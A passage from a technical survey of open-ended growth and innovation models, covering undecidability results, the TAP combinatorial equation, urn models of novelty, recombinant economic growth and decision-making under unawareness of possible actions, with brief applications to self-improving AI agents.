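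*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) instead considers deterministic, computable systems with infinitely many possible states. The paper first defines open-ended growth as complexity that always eventually rises above its present level. A program that prints every string in order meets this condition if a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper therefore defines *strong* open-ended growth, in which complexity may not keep falling back to a low level, and uses measures that count random strings as simple. One of these, *sophistication*, splits the shortest description of an object into a rule and some arbitrary data, and counts only the rule. A record of a million coin flips has low sophistication because its rule is short ("print the following")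 and the rest of its description is data.

They also call a state adapted if a short program can reconstruct the environment from it, much as an animal's memory might contain enough information to locate its food. They prove that if a system reaches adapted states infinitely often, and those states show strong open-ended growth, then no program can compute when those states occur.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the time of the $i$th adapted state. The instruction "run the system until its $i$th adapted time", together with the number $i$, would then describe that state. The instruction has a fixed length, and for infinitely many values of $i$ the number is random, so it counts only as data. At those times the sophistication of the state would grow extremely slowly, no faster than $\log\log i$. Complexity would therefore keep falling back, which contradicts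 strong growth. It follows that any program can identify at most finitely many of the adapted times.

The corollary appears to imply that no computable system in a computable environment can show strong open-ended growth, which is more than the paper claims. If the system and its environment are both computable, one can run the system and try every sufficiently short program on each state until one of them reproduces the environment. This procedure would find infinitely many adapted times, which the corollary forbids. The paper's one example is consistent with this conclusion. It is based on a model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and running it would require solving the halting problem, which no program can do.

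The theorem doesn't apply to a machine with a fixed amount of memory. It also makes undecidability a requirement for strong growth, not a cause of it. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that similar limits hold for every adequate measure of complexity, but note that a known procedure for generating "deep" strings, which take a long time to compute from their shortest descriptions, may be a counterexample.

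### Must a superhuman AI be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies gain knowledge and technology by open-ended invention.
3. So an AI that surpasses people across the board must also be able to keep inventing, and its inventions must be new to people and learnable by them.

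The definition of superhuman AI may not include endless invention. A system might surpass everyone at every task people now perform and then stop improving. Hughes and colleagues similarly point out that a program that automatically builds AI systems with the aim of passing a Turing test need not produce anything new after it succeeds.

The requirement that people can learn from the inventions is harder to defend as a necessity. Hughes and colleagues' example of the average Go player shows that a system can become too advanced for an observer to learn from. A superhuman AI might become too advanced for all of humanity, and it would then fail to be open-ended for us. The requirement makes more sense as a goal for designers, and Hughes and colleagues say that any open-ended system worth building should help human observers keep up with it.

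They also argue that training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to produce open-endedness, because people seldom record how they arrive at discoveries and because an open-ended system has to adapt to what it has already produced. Their claim is about efficiency, since they concede that all the data a superhuman AI had consumed by the end would, in principle, make up a dataset.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the definition itself. An agent could produce novel and learnable strategies forever without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much information an agent needs in order to do well. Their setting is a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, while the environment stays the same. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the environment,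 $A$ for the chosen action and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average reward. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level $\rho$ is

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} I(\theta; A),$$

where $I(\theta;A)$ is the information that the choice of action carries about $\theta$. So $B_\rho$ is the least one has to know to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent over its first $T$ choices grows in proportion to $T$.

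With a finite set of actions, this can't happen. Picking the best of eight levers takes at most three bits of information, however long the agent plays, and in general the limit is $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ for a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions. An infinite set isn't enough by itself. If there are infinitely many levers whose average payouts are independent draws from one distribution, the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than $\log T$.

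Zhu and Van Roy construct an open-ended environment that works like an endless row of switches. At each step, the agent may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward, drawn from a bell curve centred on $-1$ with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that guesses loses reward on average, and it can keep increasing its reward only by learning about more switches. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a random guess consistent with the evidence and acts on it, fails because every guess makes infinitely many switches look worthwhile. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a modified version succeeds. A variant of the environment where the reward is always 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so the reward doesn't have to grow without limit.

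This problem's designers specified every switch before the agent started. On this definition, an agent can therefore keep learning useful things forever with a fixed set of actions, if the set is infinite. A finite set limits how much the agent can learn, but the limit may be very large. For an agent whose only action is to write a one-gigabyte file, it is eight billion bits.

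## Models in which each new thing makes further things possible

Zhu and Van Roy's agent can keep learning forever because its designers gave it infinitely many switches at the start. Inventors, by contrast, can use what they make as an ingredient for what they make next. Nobody could make an aeroplane by putting an engine on a glider until both engines and gliders existed. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that lie one step from what exists now the *adjacent possible*. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) describes such a step as a small modification or a recombination of existing material. Each step adds to the things that exist and to the things that are one step away.

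The modeller decides what counts as one step. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) places the International Space Station in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry. The adjacent possible usually includes only what can be reached in one step, and the station was many steps away because its builders first needed working rockets and computers.

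### The TAP equation

TAP is short for the Theory of the Adjacent Possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, give an equation equivalent to

$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \alpha_2 \binom{M_t}{2} + \alpha_3 \binom{M_t}{3} + \dots + \alpha_{M_t} \binom{M_t}{M_t} - \mu M_t.$$

Here $M_t$ is the number of things, such as tools, species or songs, that exist at step $t$. A fraction $\mu$ of them disappears at each step, as carriages did after cars arrived. The symbol $\binom{M_t}{i}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $i$ things out of $M_t$, so ten tools give 45 pairs and 120 triples. A share $\alpha_i$ of these combinations produces something new. This share usually falls as $i$ rises, because it is harder to make many things work together. Some versions add a term for $i=1$, which represents improving a single thing without combining it with another.

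If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about $10^{38}$. Some of these are duplicates, because A and B produce C at the first step and again at every later step. Cortês and colleagues remove the duplicates and get 2, 3, 6, 59 and about $6 \times 10^{17}$, so the growth is nearly as explosive.

For real inventions, $\alpha$ must be tiny. Ten tools already allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, but Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Biocosmology* that people took thousands of years to get from tens of tools to hundreds.

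### Combining two things at a time

The equation is easy to solve if only pairs can combine. There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs among $M$ things, or roughly $M^2/2$. If time runs continuously and nothing disappears,

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{\alpha M^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M(t) = \frac{M_0}{1 - \alpha M_0 t/2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and ten things at the start, this becomes $M(t) = 10/(1 - t/20)$:

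| Time | Number of things | New things per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 18 | 100 | 50 |
| 19.8 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | Infinite | Infinite |

The first ten new things take half of the time to appear. The rule never changes, and growth is slow at first only because a few things form few pairs. The first doubling takes 10 units of time, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. These times add up to 20, so the count reaches infinity after 20 units. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the count never reaches infinity.

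Steel and colleagues study a random version, in which each combination has a small chance of producing something in any short interval. They prove that without extinction the count reaches infinity in a finite time with probability 1. The average wait for the next thing, when there are $n$ of them, is one divided by the rate at which new things appear. For pairs with $\alpha = 0.01$ and ten things at the start, the waits add up to

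$$\sum_{n=10}^{\infty} \frac{2}{0.01\,n(n-1)} = \frac{200}{9} \approx 22,$$

with a standard deviation of about 4.

Extinction rarely holds this growth at a steady level. In the continuous example, losing 5% of the things per unit of time would exactly cancel the initial growth. A slightly lower rate would lead to an explosion, and a slightly higher one would eventually leave nothing. Steel and colleagues ran ten simulations with extinction. Seven exploded and three died out. Cortês and colleagues tried to balance growth and extinction in a version that allows combinations of any size. Their simulation exploded after 85 steps when nothing went extinct, and after 686 steps when the extinction rate was within 0.02% of the balancing value.

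No real collection becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before $t = 20$. Switching from continuous time to separate steps keeps the count finite, but the count can still pass the number of particles in the observable universe within a few steps. The more basic problem is the constant $\alpha$, which requires the same share of pairs to yield something new in every unit of time. People must therefore try out pairs as fast as new ones appear, and the number of pairs grows from 45 at the start to 499,500 when the count reaches 1,000.

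If inventors can instead test at most 500 pairs per unit of time, and one test in a hundred succeeds, they reach this limit at about $t = 13.7$, when there are 32 things. After that they add five things per unit of time, reaching about 63 at $t = 20$ instead of infinitely many. Cortês and colleagues suggest an equation in which the number of inventors limits testing, but they leave it for future work.

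### Discovery one draw at a time

Tria and colleagues model discovery as drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with a few balls of different colours. At every step someone draws a ball at random, records its colour, and puts it back with $\rho$ more balls of the same colour, which makes familiar colours more likely. If the colour has not come up before, they also add $\nu + 1$ balls of entirely new colours. In the same way, a listener who discovers a singer may then find the singer's other songs.

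Let $D$ be the number of different colours drawn so far. Each discovery uses up one undrawn colour and adds $\nu+1$, a net gain of $\nu$. After many draws, the chance that the next one brings a new colour is therefore about

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx \frac{\nu D}{(\nu+1)D + \rho t}.$$

If $\nu < \rho$, then $D$ becomes small compared with $t$. The right-hand side is then close to $\nu D/\rho t$, which gives $D \propto t^{\nu/\rho}$. If $\nu > \rho$, one can try a solution of the form $D = ct$, and the equation gives $c = (\nu-\rho)/(\nu+1)$. The full set of results is:

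| Case | Growth of $D$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu < \rho$ | $t^{\nu/\rho}$ | With $\nu=5$ and $\rho=8$, a hundred times as many draws give about 18 times as many colours |
| $\nu = \rho$ | $t/\log t$ | New colours become rarer, but very slowly |
| $\nu > \rho$ | $t$ | With $\nu=8$ and $\rho=5$, one draw in three eventually gives a new colour |

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares this with an older urn model by Hoppe, in which new colours appear but do not bring others with them. In Hoppe's urn, the number of colours grows only logarithmically.

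Every discovery enlarges the adjacent possible in both the urn with triggering and the TAP equation. But the number of colours discovered in the urn never grows explosively, because each draw can reveal at most one new colour. So an expanding set of possibilities is not enough for explosive growth. In the TAP equation, explosive growth also requires the number of trials to keep up with the number of combinations.

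### The number of combinations and the value of the best one

In *Recombinant growth*, Weitzman (1998) bases a theory of economic growth on the limit to how many ideas people can try. New ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses plant varieties. The possible combinations soon far outnumber those people can develop, so growth depends on how many they can turn into something usable. If a larger economy pays for proportionally more of this work, growth is exponential.

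Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, asks how good the best combination is. With $N$ ingredients, each of which can go into a recipe or stay out, there are $2^N$ recipes. Each has a productivity drawn at random from some distribution. A simple thin-tailed distribution, meaning one in which very high values are extremely rare, is

$$P(X > x) = e^{-x}.$$

Among $K$ recipes, the expected number with a productivity above $x$ is $Ke^{-x}$. The best recipe should lie roughly where this number falls to one:

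$$Ke^{-x} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \ln K = \ln 2^N = N \ln 2 \approx 0.69N.$$

The logarithm cancels the combinatorial growth in the number of recipes. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the number of recipes grows far faster than exponentially, but the productivity of the best recipe still grows by only 2% a year.

With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as $P(X > x) = x^{-2}$ for $x \geq 1$, the best of $K$ recipes is around $\sqrt{K}$ instead:

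| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, thin tail | Best recipe, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | 14 | About 1,000 |
| 40 | About 1 trillion | 28 | About 1 million |
| 80 | About $10^{24}$ | 55 | About 1 trillion |

The number of possible combinations therefore does not determine their value. Someone who expects explosive progress because combinations multiply must also believe either that extremely good combinations are fairly common or that most new combinations add value.

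Jones's calculation assumes that people evaluate every recipe the ingredients allow. With 100 ingredients there are about $10^{30}$ recipes, too many to try one by one. If the number of recipes people tried grew only exponentially, the best recipe drawn from a thin-tailed distribution would improve by a constant amount each year, which is slower than exponential growth. The calculation also treats the recipes' productivities as independent, although recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar productivity. A researcher who could use that similarity to skip bad recipes would need far fewer trials.

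Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, avoid the question of value by setting economic output to

$$Y_t = M_t K_t^{\beta} L_t^{1-\beta},$$

where $M_t$ is the number of types of goods, $K_t$ is capital and $L_t$ is population. Doubling the number of types then doubles output from the same capital and labour. They defend this by counting only goods that add value, since people have little reason to make a new good unless it replaces something worth less. This is a good reason to think that each new good adds something, but not that the thousandth good raises output as much as the tenth.

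Counts can mislead in the same way for self-improving agents, which sometimes build tools they never use.

### A growing space or only a growing number

The TAP equation predicts how many things there will be, but it does not describe any of them. If $M$ rises from 99 to 100, the new thing could be a flute or a fish hook. *Biocosmology* nevertheless offers the theory as a substitute for a fixed space of possible states, on the grounds that nobody can say in advance what evolution will do next.

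*Biocosmology* measures the number of possibilities by counting subsets. From $a$, $b$ and $c$, one can form the combination $\{a,b,c\}$, treat it as a single unit and combine it with $a$ again, which gives $\{a,\{a,b,c\}\}$. The count includes combinations that could never exist for lack of material. A simple program can list all of these nested combinations, stage by stage, just as it can list all the strings over an alphabet. The equation therefore counts combinations from a fixed set, even though $M$ keeps growing. Kauffman's argument that algorithms cannot find new uses for objects does not rely on this equation.

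Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, adopt a three-part classification of novelty. The simplest kind gives an existing variable a new value, as when a person in an economic model becomes more cautious. A more demanding kind changes the model, for example by adding a variable. The most demanding kind changes the theory behind the model, and they regard only this kind as open-ended. A rise in $M$ is a new value of an existing variable, so the TAP equation represents only the simplest kind. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, similarly objects that models of the brain start from a fixed set of parts, although in biology one often cannot list all the parts beforehand.

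*Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that the urn can also be thought of as having infinitely many colours, so giving each ball its own colour may be less of an improvement than it appears. The equivalence is exact for a slightly modified urn. According to *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025), that version represents a standard random process called the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process. The same process results from choosing probabilities for infinitely many colours before the first draw and then always drawing from that fixed list. An observer who sees only the sequence of colours therefore can't tell whether new ones entered the urn along the way or were in it from the start.

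The evidence for the urn is hard to interpret. Tria and colleagues looked at edits to Wikipedia pages, tags that people attach to web links, words in books, and songs and artists on a music site. In each case the number of different items grew as a power of the length of the sequence, with exponents from 0.45 for words to 0.78 for tags. At 0.45, a text ten times as long has about 2.8 times as many different words. The urn can match any of these exponents with a suitable ratio $\nu/\rho$. But Tria and colleagues acknowledge that drawing at random from a fixed list whose frequencies follow a power law gives the same pattern.

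Tria and colleagues have stronger evidence that one novelty leads to another. Songs by the same artist clustered in time much more than in shuffled versions of the same data, and so did related Wikipedia pages. The basic urn has no such links between colours, but an extended version that favours related colours reproduced the clustering. However, most of these novelties were new only to a particular person. A listener who follows links through an existing music catalogue would also produce clusters, without adding a song to it. Tria and colleagues could observe only what people did, so their data can't show that the possibilities open to those people grew.

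### Fitting the equations to history

Steel and colleagues think the TAP equation fits the history of human tools, at least qualitatively, from perhaps a dozen stone tools to the billions of goods today. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) extends the claim to molecules and living species. There, $M$ can be either the number of things or the number of parts in the most complex one. The terms of the equation count ways to choose from a collection, so their meaning is unclear when $M$ is the number of parts in a single object. A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise is also a loose pattern, and many other equations produce it.

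The most detailed attempt is by Koppl and colleagues, who fitted a model to world output from AD 1 to 2015. They started with 50 or 88 types of goods, allowed at most four to combine at once, and set the other parameters so that the curve matched the record reasonably well. Their explanation of the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, because the same tinkering would sooner or later have led to a takeoff somewhere. But they took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it, and population also rose steeply, so part of the steep rise in output comes from this input.

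Steel and colleagues point out that output per person has a similar shape, so population cannot be the whole explanation. They also consider a rival account, in which mass production, international transport and computing raised the rate of innovation from a low level over a century or two. They answer that earlier combinations produced these causes too. That may be true, but it makes their model hard to test, because almost any cause of faster innovation would fit it.

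Predicting the date of a takeoff is harder still. For a continuous version with combinations of every size, *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) finds that the time left before the explosion is proportional to $2^{-M_0}$, where $M_0$ is the initial number of items. Someone who missed ten items in the initial count would expect a wait about a thousand times too long. Cortês and colleagues also describe a variant in which items mostly improve on their own and combinations very rarely succeed. In one run, the count grew exponentially for about 200 steps and then exploded, and the earlier data showed essentially no sign that this would happen. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion that extrapolate a smooth trend have the same problem.

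Koppl and colleagues recall an earlier forecast of this kind. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues estimated that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing since about 1970.

### Applying the equation to AI

*A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (Marín, 2025) uses a resource-limited version of the TAP equation to explain why larger language models sometimes gain abilities suddenly. Marín compares a model choosing its next word to a cell in a developing organism, because in both cases earlier steps shape what can follow. The paper also reports experiments with three models.

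The comparison does not establish that the set of possibilities grows. A language model chooses each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, and the text so far changes the probabilities without adding to the vocabulary. The influence of earlier words on later ones also does not explain why a larger model can do something that a smaller one cannot, since it is present in both.

A coding agent that saves its own tools would be a closer match, because later tools can call earlier ones. To apply the equation, a researcher would have to measure how many tools there are, what share of their combinations the agent tries, and how many of the results help with new tasks. The agent's evaluator would probably matter most. If the agent can test a tool by running it for a second on files it already has, adding computers allows more tests. If each test takes a week in a laboratory, most of the extra combinations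 would go untested.

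## Choosing well when some actions are still unknown

An agent that can't test every combination of its tools has to decide when to stop looking for new combinations and use the ones it already has. That decision is harder when the agent can't specify what it is looking for.

Suppose a programmer has to convert a thousand files and is choosing between editing them by hand and writing a script. If she doesn't know how long the script would take to write, she is uncertain about the value of an action she is considering. She may also have never heard of a command that converts all the files at once, which is called *unawareness*. Because she has no representation of that action, she can't assign it even a low value or a probability for how well it would work.

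### Why expected utility needs a list

In standard decision theory, an agent gives each act $a$ the expected utility

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} p(s)\, u(a, s),$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $p(s)$ is the probability of a state and $u(a,s)$ is the value of what the act brings about in that state. The agent then picks the act with the highest total. An act that is missing from the list can't win, however good it is.

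A missing act can also leave gaps in the list of states. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, define a state as a full account of which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are $2^2 = 4$ states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by hand | On time | On time | Late | Late |
| Write a script | On time | Late | On time | Late |

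The programmer's old probabilities covered only the original four states. She needs $2^3 = 8$ states if she discovers a third act, or $3^2 = 9$ if she instead discovers a third consequence, such as corrupted files.

Ordinary Bayesian learning can't supply the unknown actions. As Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, an agent who learns that $A$ is true should change its probability for $B$ to $P(A \,\&\, B)/P(A)$. This formula rules out possibilities the agent already had in mind, but it can't add new ones or raise a probability that was zero.

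An agent can still reason about unknown actions as a group if it realises that it may be missing some. Suppose the programmer values the script at 8. Searching for something better would cost her 1, and she thinks it has a 20% chance of turning up an act worth 15. The search is then worth

$$0.2 \times 15 + 0.8 \times 8 - 1 = 8.4,$$

so she should search. She has replaced an act she can't describe with one she can, "search for half an hour", but she needed an estimate of how often such searches succeed.

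### Adding an action for exploring

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of a task in reinforcement learning, to agents that don't know all their possible actions. In the ordinary model, the agent may have to learn what its actions do, but it knows which actions it has. In the extended model, it starts out knowing only some of them and has one extra action, $a_0$, for exploring. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.

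The chance of success is $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of actions still to be found in that state and $t-1$ is the number of failed attempts so far. How $D$ changes with $t$ depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out. Someone who tests possible actions at random has the same chance every time. Halpern and colleagues expect $D$ to fall for a person looking for a proof, because failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. That reason doesn't quite fit their definition, since $D$ already assumes that something remains to be found. But failure also suggests that any remaining proof is hard to find, which would still make $D$ fall.

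The agent learns to act *near-optimally* if, for any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ it eventually earns an average reward within $\epsilon$ of the best possible with all the actions. The comparison includes only policies that reach their long-run average within a given number of steps. Whether the agent can learn this depends on the sum of $D(1,t)$ over all attempts $t$. The case of one missing action matters because Halpern and colleagues assume that finding a missing action is at least as easy when more are missing.

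| Sum of $D(1,t)$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Finite, with every $D(1,t)$ below 1 | No method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour |
| Infinite | Their algorithm, URMAX, learns to act near-optimally |
| At least $m_1 \ln T + m_2$ after $T$ attempts, with $m_1 > 0$ | URMAX learns in polynomial time |
| Grows only as fast as $\ln \ln T$ | URMAX learns, but may need exponential time |

Polynomial time means the time needed is at most some fixed power of quantities such as the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The impossibility result assumes that the missing actions could yield more reward than the known ones and that there are at least two states, because with one state the relevant sum is that of $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of missing actions.

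To see why the sum matters, suppose one action is missing and the chance of finding it on attempt $t$ is $1/t$. Counting starts at $t=2$, because a chance of $1/1$ would end the search at once. The probability that every attempt up to number $n$ fails is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

This goes to zero, so an agent that keeps searching finds the action with probability 1. If the chance is $1/t^2$ instead, each factor is $1 - 1/t^2 = \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{t+1}{t}$, and the product is

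$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t^2}\right) = \frac{n+1}{2n},$$

which never falls below one half. An agent that searches forever therefore has a 50% chance of never finding the action. Halpern and colleagues use this as their example of an unlearnable problem, and they let the agent know that exactly one action is missing and what it pays. If the known action pays 1 and the missing one pays 10, no method can expect an average above 5.5.

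The number of attempts needed to find the action with a given probability shows the difference between fast and slow learning:

| Chance of success on attempt $t$ | For a 90% chance | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| $1/t$ | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| $1/(t \ln t)$ | 9 | About 14 billion | More than $10^{100}$ |
| $1/t^2$ | Never | Never | Never |

The second and third searches are equally good at first. After nine attempts at each kind of problem, an agent would have little evidence about which one it faced.

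URMAX assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, so it keeps trying the action until it has enough data to replace that assumption. It also explores in each state until the chance of having missed an action there is small. It doesn't require the number of states or actions in advance. Instead, it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them, so it never finishes, and the agent may not know when its behaviour has become near-optimal.

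An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can still take very long. With ten states, a maximum reward of 1, an error of at most 0.1 and policies that take ten steps to settle, the agent would try each action in each state about 64 billion times under the paper's formula. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a practical system would use a shortcut.

Halpern and colleagues also give a case in which the agent needs to know how many actions there could be. Suppose each missing action is harder to find when more are missing, with $D(j,t) = 1/(t+j)$. The chance that $t$ attempts all fail is then $j/(t+j)$. After 90 failures, that chance is 10% if ten actions are missing and 90% if 810 are. A long run of failures would be weak evidence that nothing was left to find, and the agent could be missing most of the available reward. Halpern and colleagues consider such a search unnatural, but their main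 theorems rely on ruling it out.

### A robot that learned to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) tried the method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge. Each action set six leg joints four times in sequence. With three positions per joint, there were $(3^6)^4$, or about 282 billion, possible actions. An action counted as useful if the robot moved without falling over.

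In 24 hours of random search, the robot found 89 useful actions and combined them into a way of walking. With only two positions per joint, it found 131 useful actions but walked less well. It did best, finding 180 useful actions, when a human expert gave it hints in advance, such as that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. However, that version also used finer settings for the ankles. Bad hints made it worse than random search. Each condition had only one run, so the size of these differences isn't reliable. But a simpler program that tried random sequences found no stable way of walking in the same time.

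The hints also matter in theory. Rong and colleagues prove that if a teacher guarantees at least some fixed chance of success on every attempt, the time needed depends on the number of useful actions rather than the number of possible ones.

The robot's unawareness was limited. Its designers could describe every one of the 282 billion sequences but didn't know which would work. Growth in this case comes from finding more of a fixed set within a budget. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics. Every proof technique can be described in English, so one could say a mathematician is searching the set of English texts, but she doesn't think of her search that way. They leave the larger set out of their formal model for this reason, and because an agent's idea of what it is searching may change as it learns.

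### Keeping old beliefs when new possibilities appear

Once an agent becomes aware of something new, it must decide what to do with its old probabilities. Karni and Vierø consider three kinds of discovery. Columbus found a new consequence of sailing west. Fermi's nuclear chain reaction was a new act that led to familiar consequences, such as electricity and explosions. French doctors in Panama put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The discovery that mosquitoes breeding in such water spread yellow fever revealed a new link between a known act and a known consequence.

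Their rule is *reverse Bayesianism*, which requires the ratios between old probabilities to stay the same. If $P$ is the agent's probability function before the discovery and $P^+$ the one after it, then for any two incompatible old possibilities $A$ and $B$ with positive probability,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}.$$

Suppose a conversion script has crashed. The programmer thinks a damaged file is 60% likely to be the cause, a full disk 30% and a lost connection 10%. She then realises that another program might have locked the files, and gives this a probability of 20%. Under the rule, she scales the others down to 48%, 24% and 8%, so a damaged file is still twice as likely as a full disk. The rule doesn't cover how she should choose the 20%.

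The rule helps even less with a new act. In Karni and Vierø's model, a new act splits each old state into several, according to what the new act would lead to, and the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the old state. Suppose the programmer had given each of her four states 25% and then found the conversion command. Each state would split into one where the command finishes on time and one where it finishes late. The rule keeps each pair's total at 25% but does not determine the division within each pair, which is her estimate of whether the new command works.

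### Cases where the rule seems wrong

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. They use the example of a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. You think the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If you then realise the language might be easy or hard to follow, each of your possibilities splits in two. If you realise the film might be a drama, you gain a possibility outside all the old ones. They state reverse Bayesianism for simple propositions such as "the film is German". Under this rule, if you thought German was twice as likely as French before either discovery, you should still think so afterwards.

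This can go wrong if the new possibility is connected to the old ones. Suppose that at this cinema thrillers are always German, while comedies and dramas are always French. You think a thriller is twice as likely as a comedy, so German is twice as likely as French. Then it occurs to you that the film might be a drama, and you give this 40%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller (German) | 67% | 40% |
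| Comedy (French) | 33% | 20% |
| Drama (French) | Not considered | 40% |
| Total for German | 67% | 40% |
| Total for French | 33% | 60% |

You have kept the ratio of thrillers to comedies, but French is now more likely than German. You could have kept both ratios only by giving dramas a probability of zero.

Karni and Vierø can accept this case because, in their model, new states are incompatible with all the old ones and the rule applies only among the old ones. So "a German thriller" is still twice as likely as "a French comedy". Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the defences of the rule are arguably sound within the models they were made for.

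Splitting an old possibility can cause trouble for the narrower version too. Suppose a coding agent's program fails a test, and the agent assigns an 80% chance to the program being wrong and a 20% chance to the test being wrong. It then considers for the first time that a test can depend on the time zone of the computer running it. This splits the possibility that the test is wrong, but adds nothing outside the original two possibilities. The rule would keep the odds at four to one. But the agent may have settled on 20% partly because it had no explanation for how the test could be wrong, and in that case it now has a reason to raise that figure.

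A defender could say that the agent has done two things, and that the rule covers only one of them. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes this kind of split in reply to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. The agent first revises its picture of what is possible, and then extends its beliefs to the new picture. Steele and Stefánsson themselves conclude that the agent replaces its old set of possibilities with a new one, so there may be no clear line between the beliefs that a discovery affects and those it doesn't.

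The rule is a useful default for a self-improving system, because an agent that had to reconsider everything it knew after writing each new tool would get little done. But the old ratios should change when a new tool provides information about old options. For example, a program that measures speed might show that a trusted method is slow.

### Learning when new actions keep arriving

Reinforcement learning has a practical version of the same problem. A neural network that chooses among ten actions usually has one output for each, so an eleventh action needs a new output that the network has not learned to use. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that receives new actions in batches. They presented their work as a first step on a problem that few researchers had studied.

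The LAICA method assumes that every action, including those yet to arrive, has a position in a hidden space, and that actions close together in this space have similar effects. For example, two tutorial videos might be close because they cover the same topic at the same level. One part of the agent's network picks a point in an estimated version of the space, and another part finds an available action that fits it. When a batch of new actions arrives, the agent first learns where they belong in the space by observing what they do, which doesn't require rewards. Then it improves its choice of points. The part that picks points stays the same size however many actions there are.

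Chandak and colleagues also bound how much an agent loses by not yet having every action:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma \rho\, \epsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2} R_{\max}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $\rho$ limits how quickly effects can change between nearby actions, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The remaining term, $\epsilon_k$, should be the greatest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The paper defines it by distances between available actions, but a hundred near-copies of one action would be close together and could still all be far from any useful action. If the batches eventually cover the whole space, the loss shrinks to zero. New actions therefore matter less and less, whereas in the TAP equation each new thing speeds up the arrival of the next.

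"Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set" tested LAICA on a maze with 256 movements, a recommender for 1,498 video tutorials and another for 1,843 tools in an editing program. The two recommenders served simulated users based on records of real clicks. Each test divided the actions at random into five equal sets and released them one set at a time. One rival method started learning from scratch after every release, and another kept its old network and added outputs. The better version of LAICA scored almost twice as well as either rival.

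LAICA was already ahead before the second set of actions arrived, so part of that lead had nothing to do with new actions. The actions were also divided into sets at random, which made the test easier because each new set resembled the earlier ones. Chandak and colleagues don't expect the method to work well when new actions are unrelated to the old ones, as tutorials on a completely new subject would be.

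*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) presents the same model within a wider treatment of recommendation systems. The tool-building coding agents of 2025 and 2026 do not need new outputs for new tools, because a language model can call a tool by writing its name. However, the agents still have to learn when a tool is worth using.

### What the models still fix in advance

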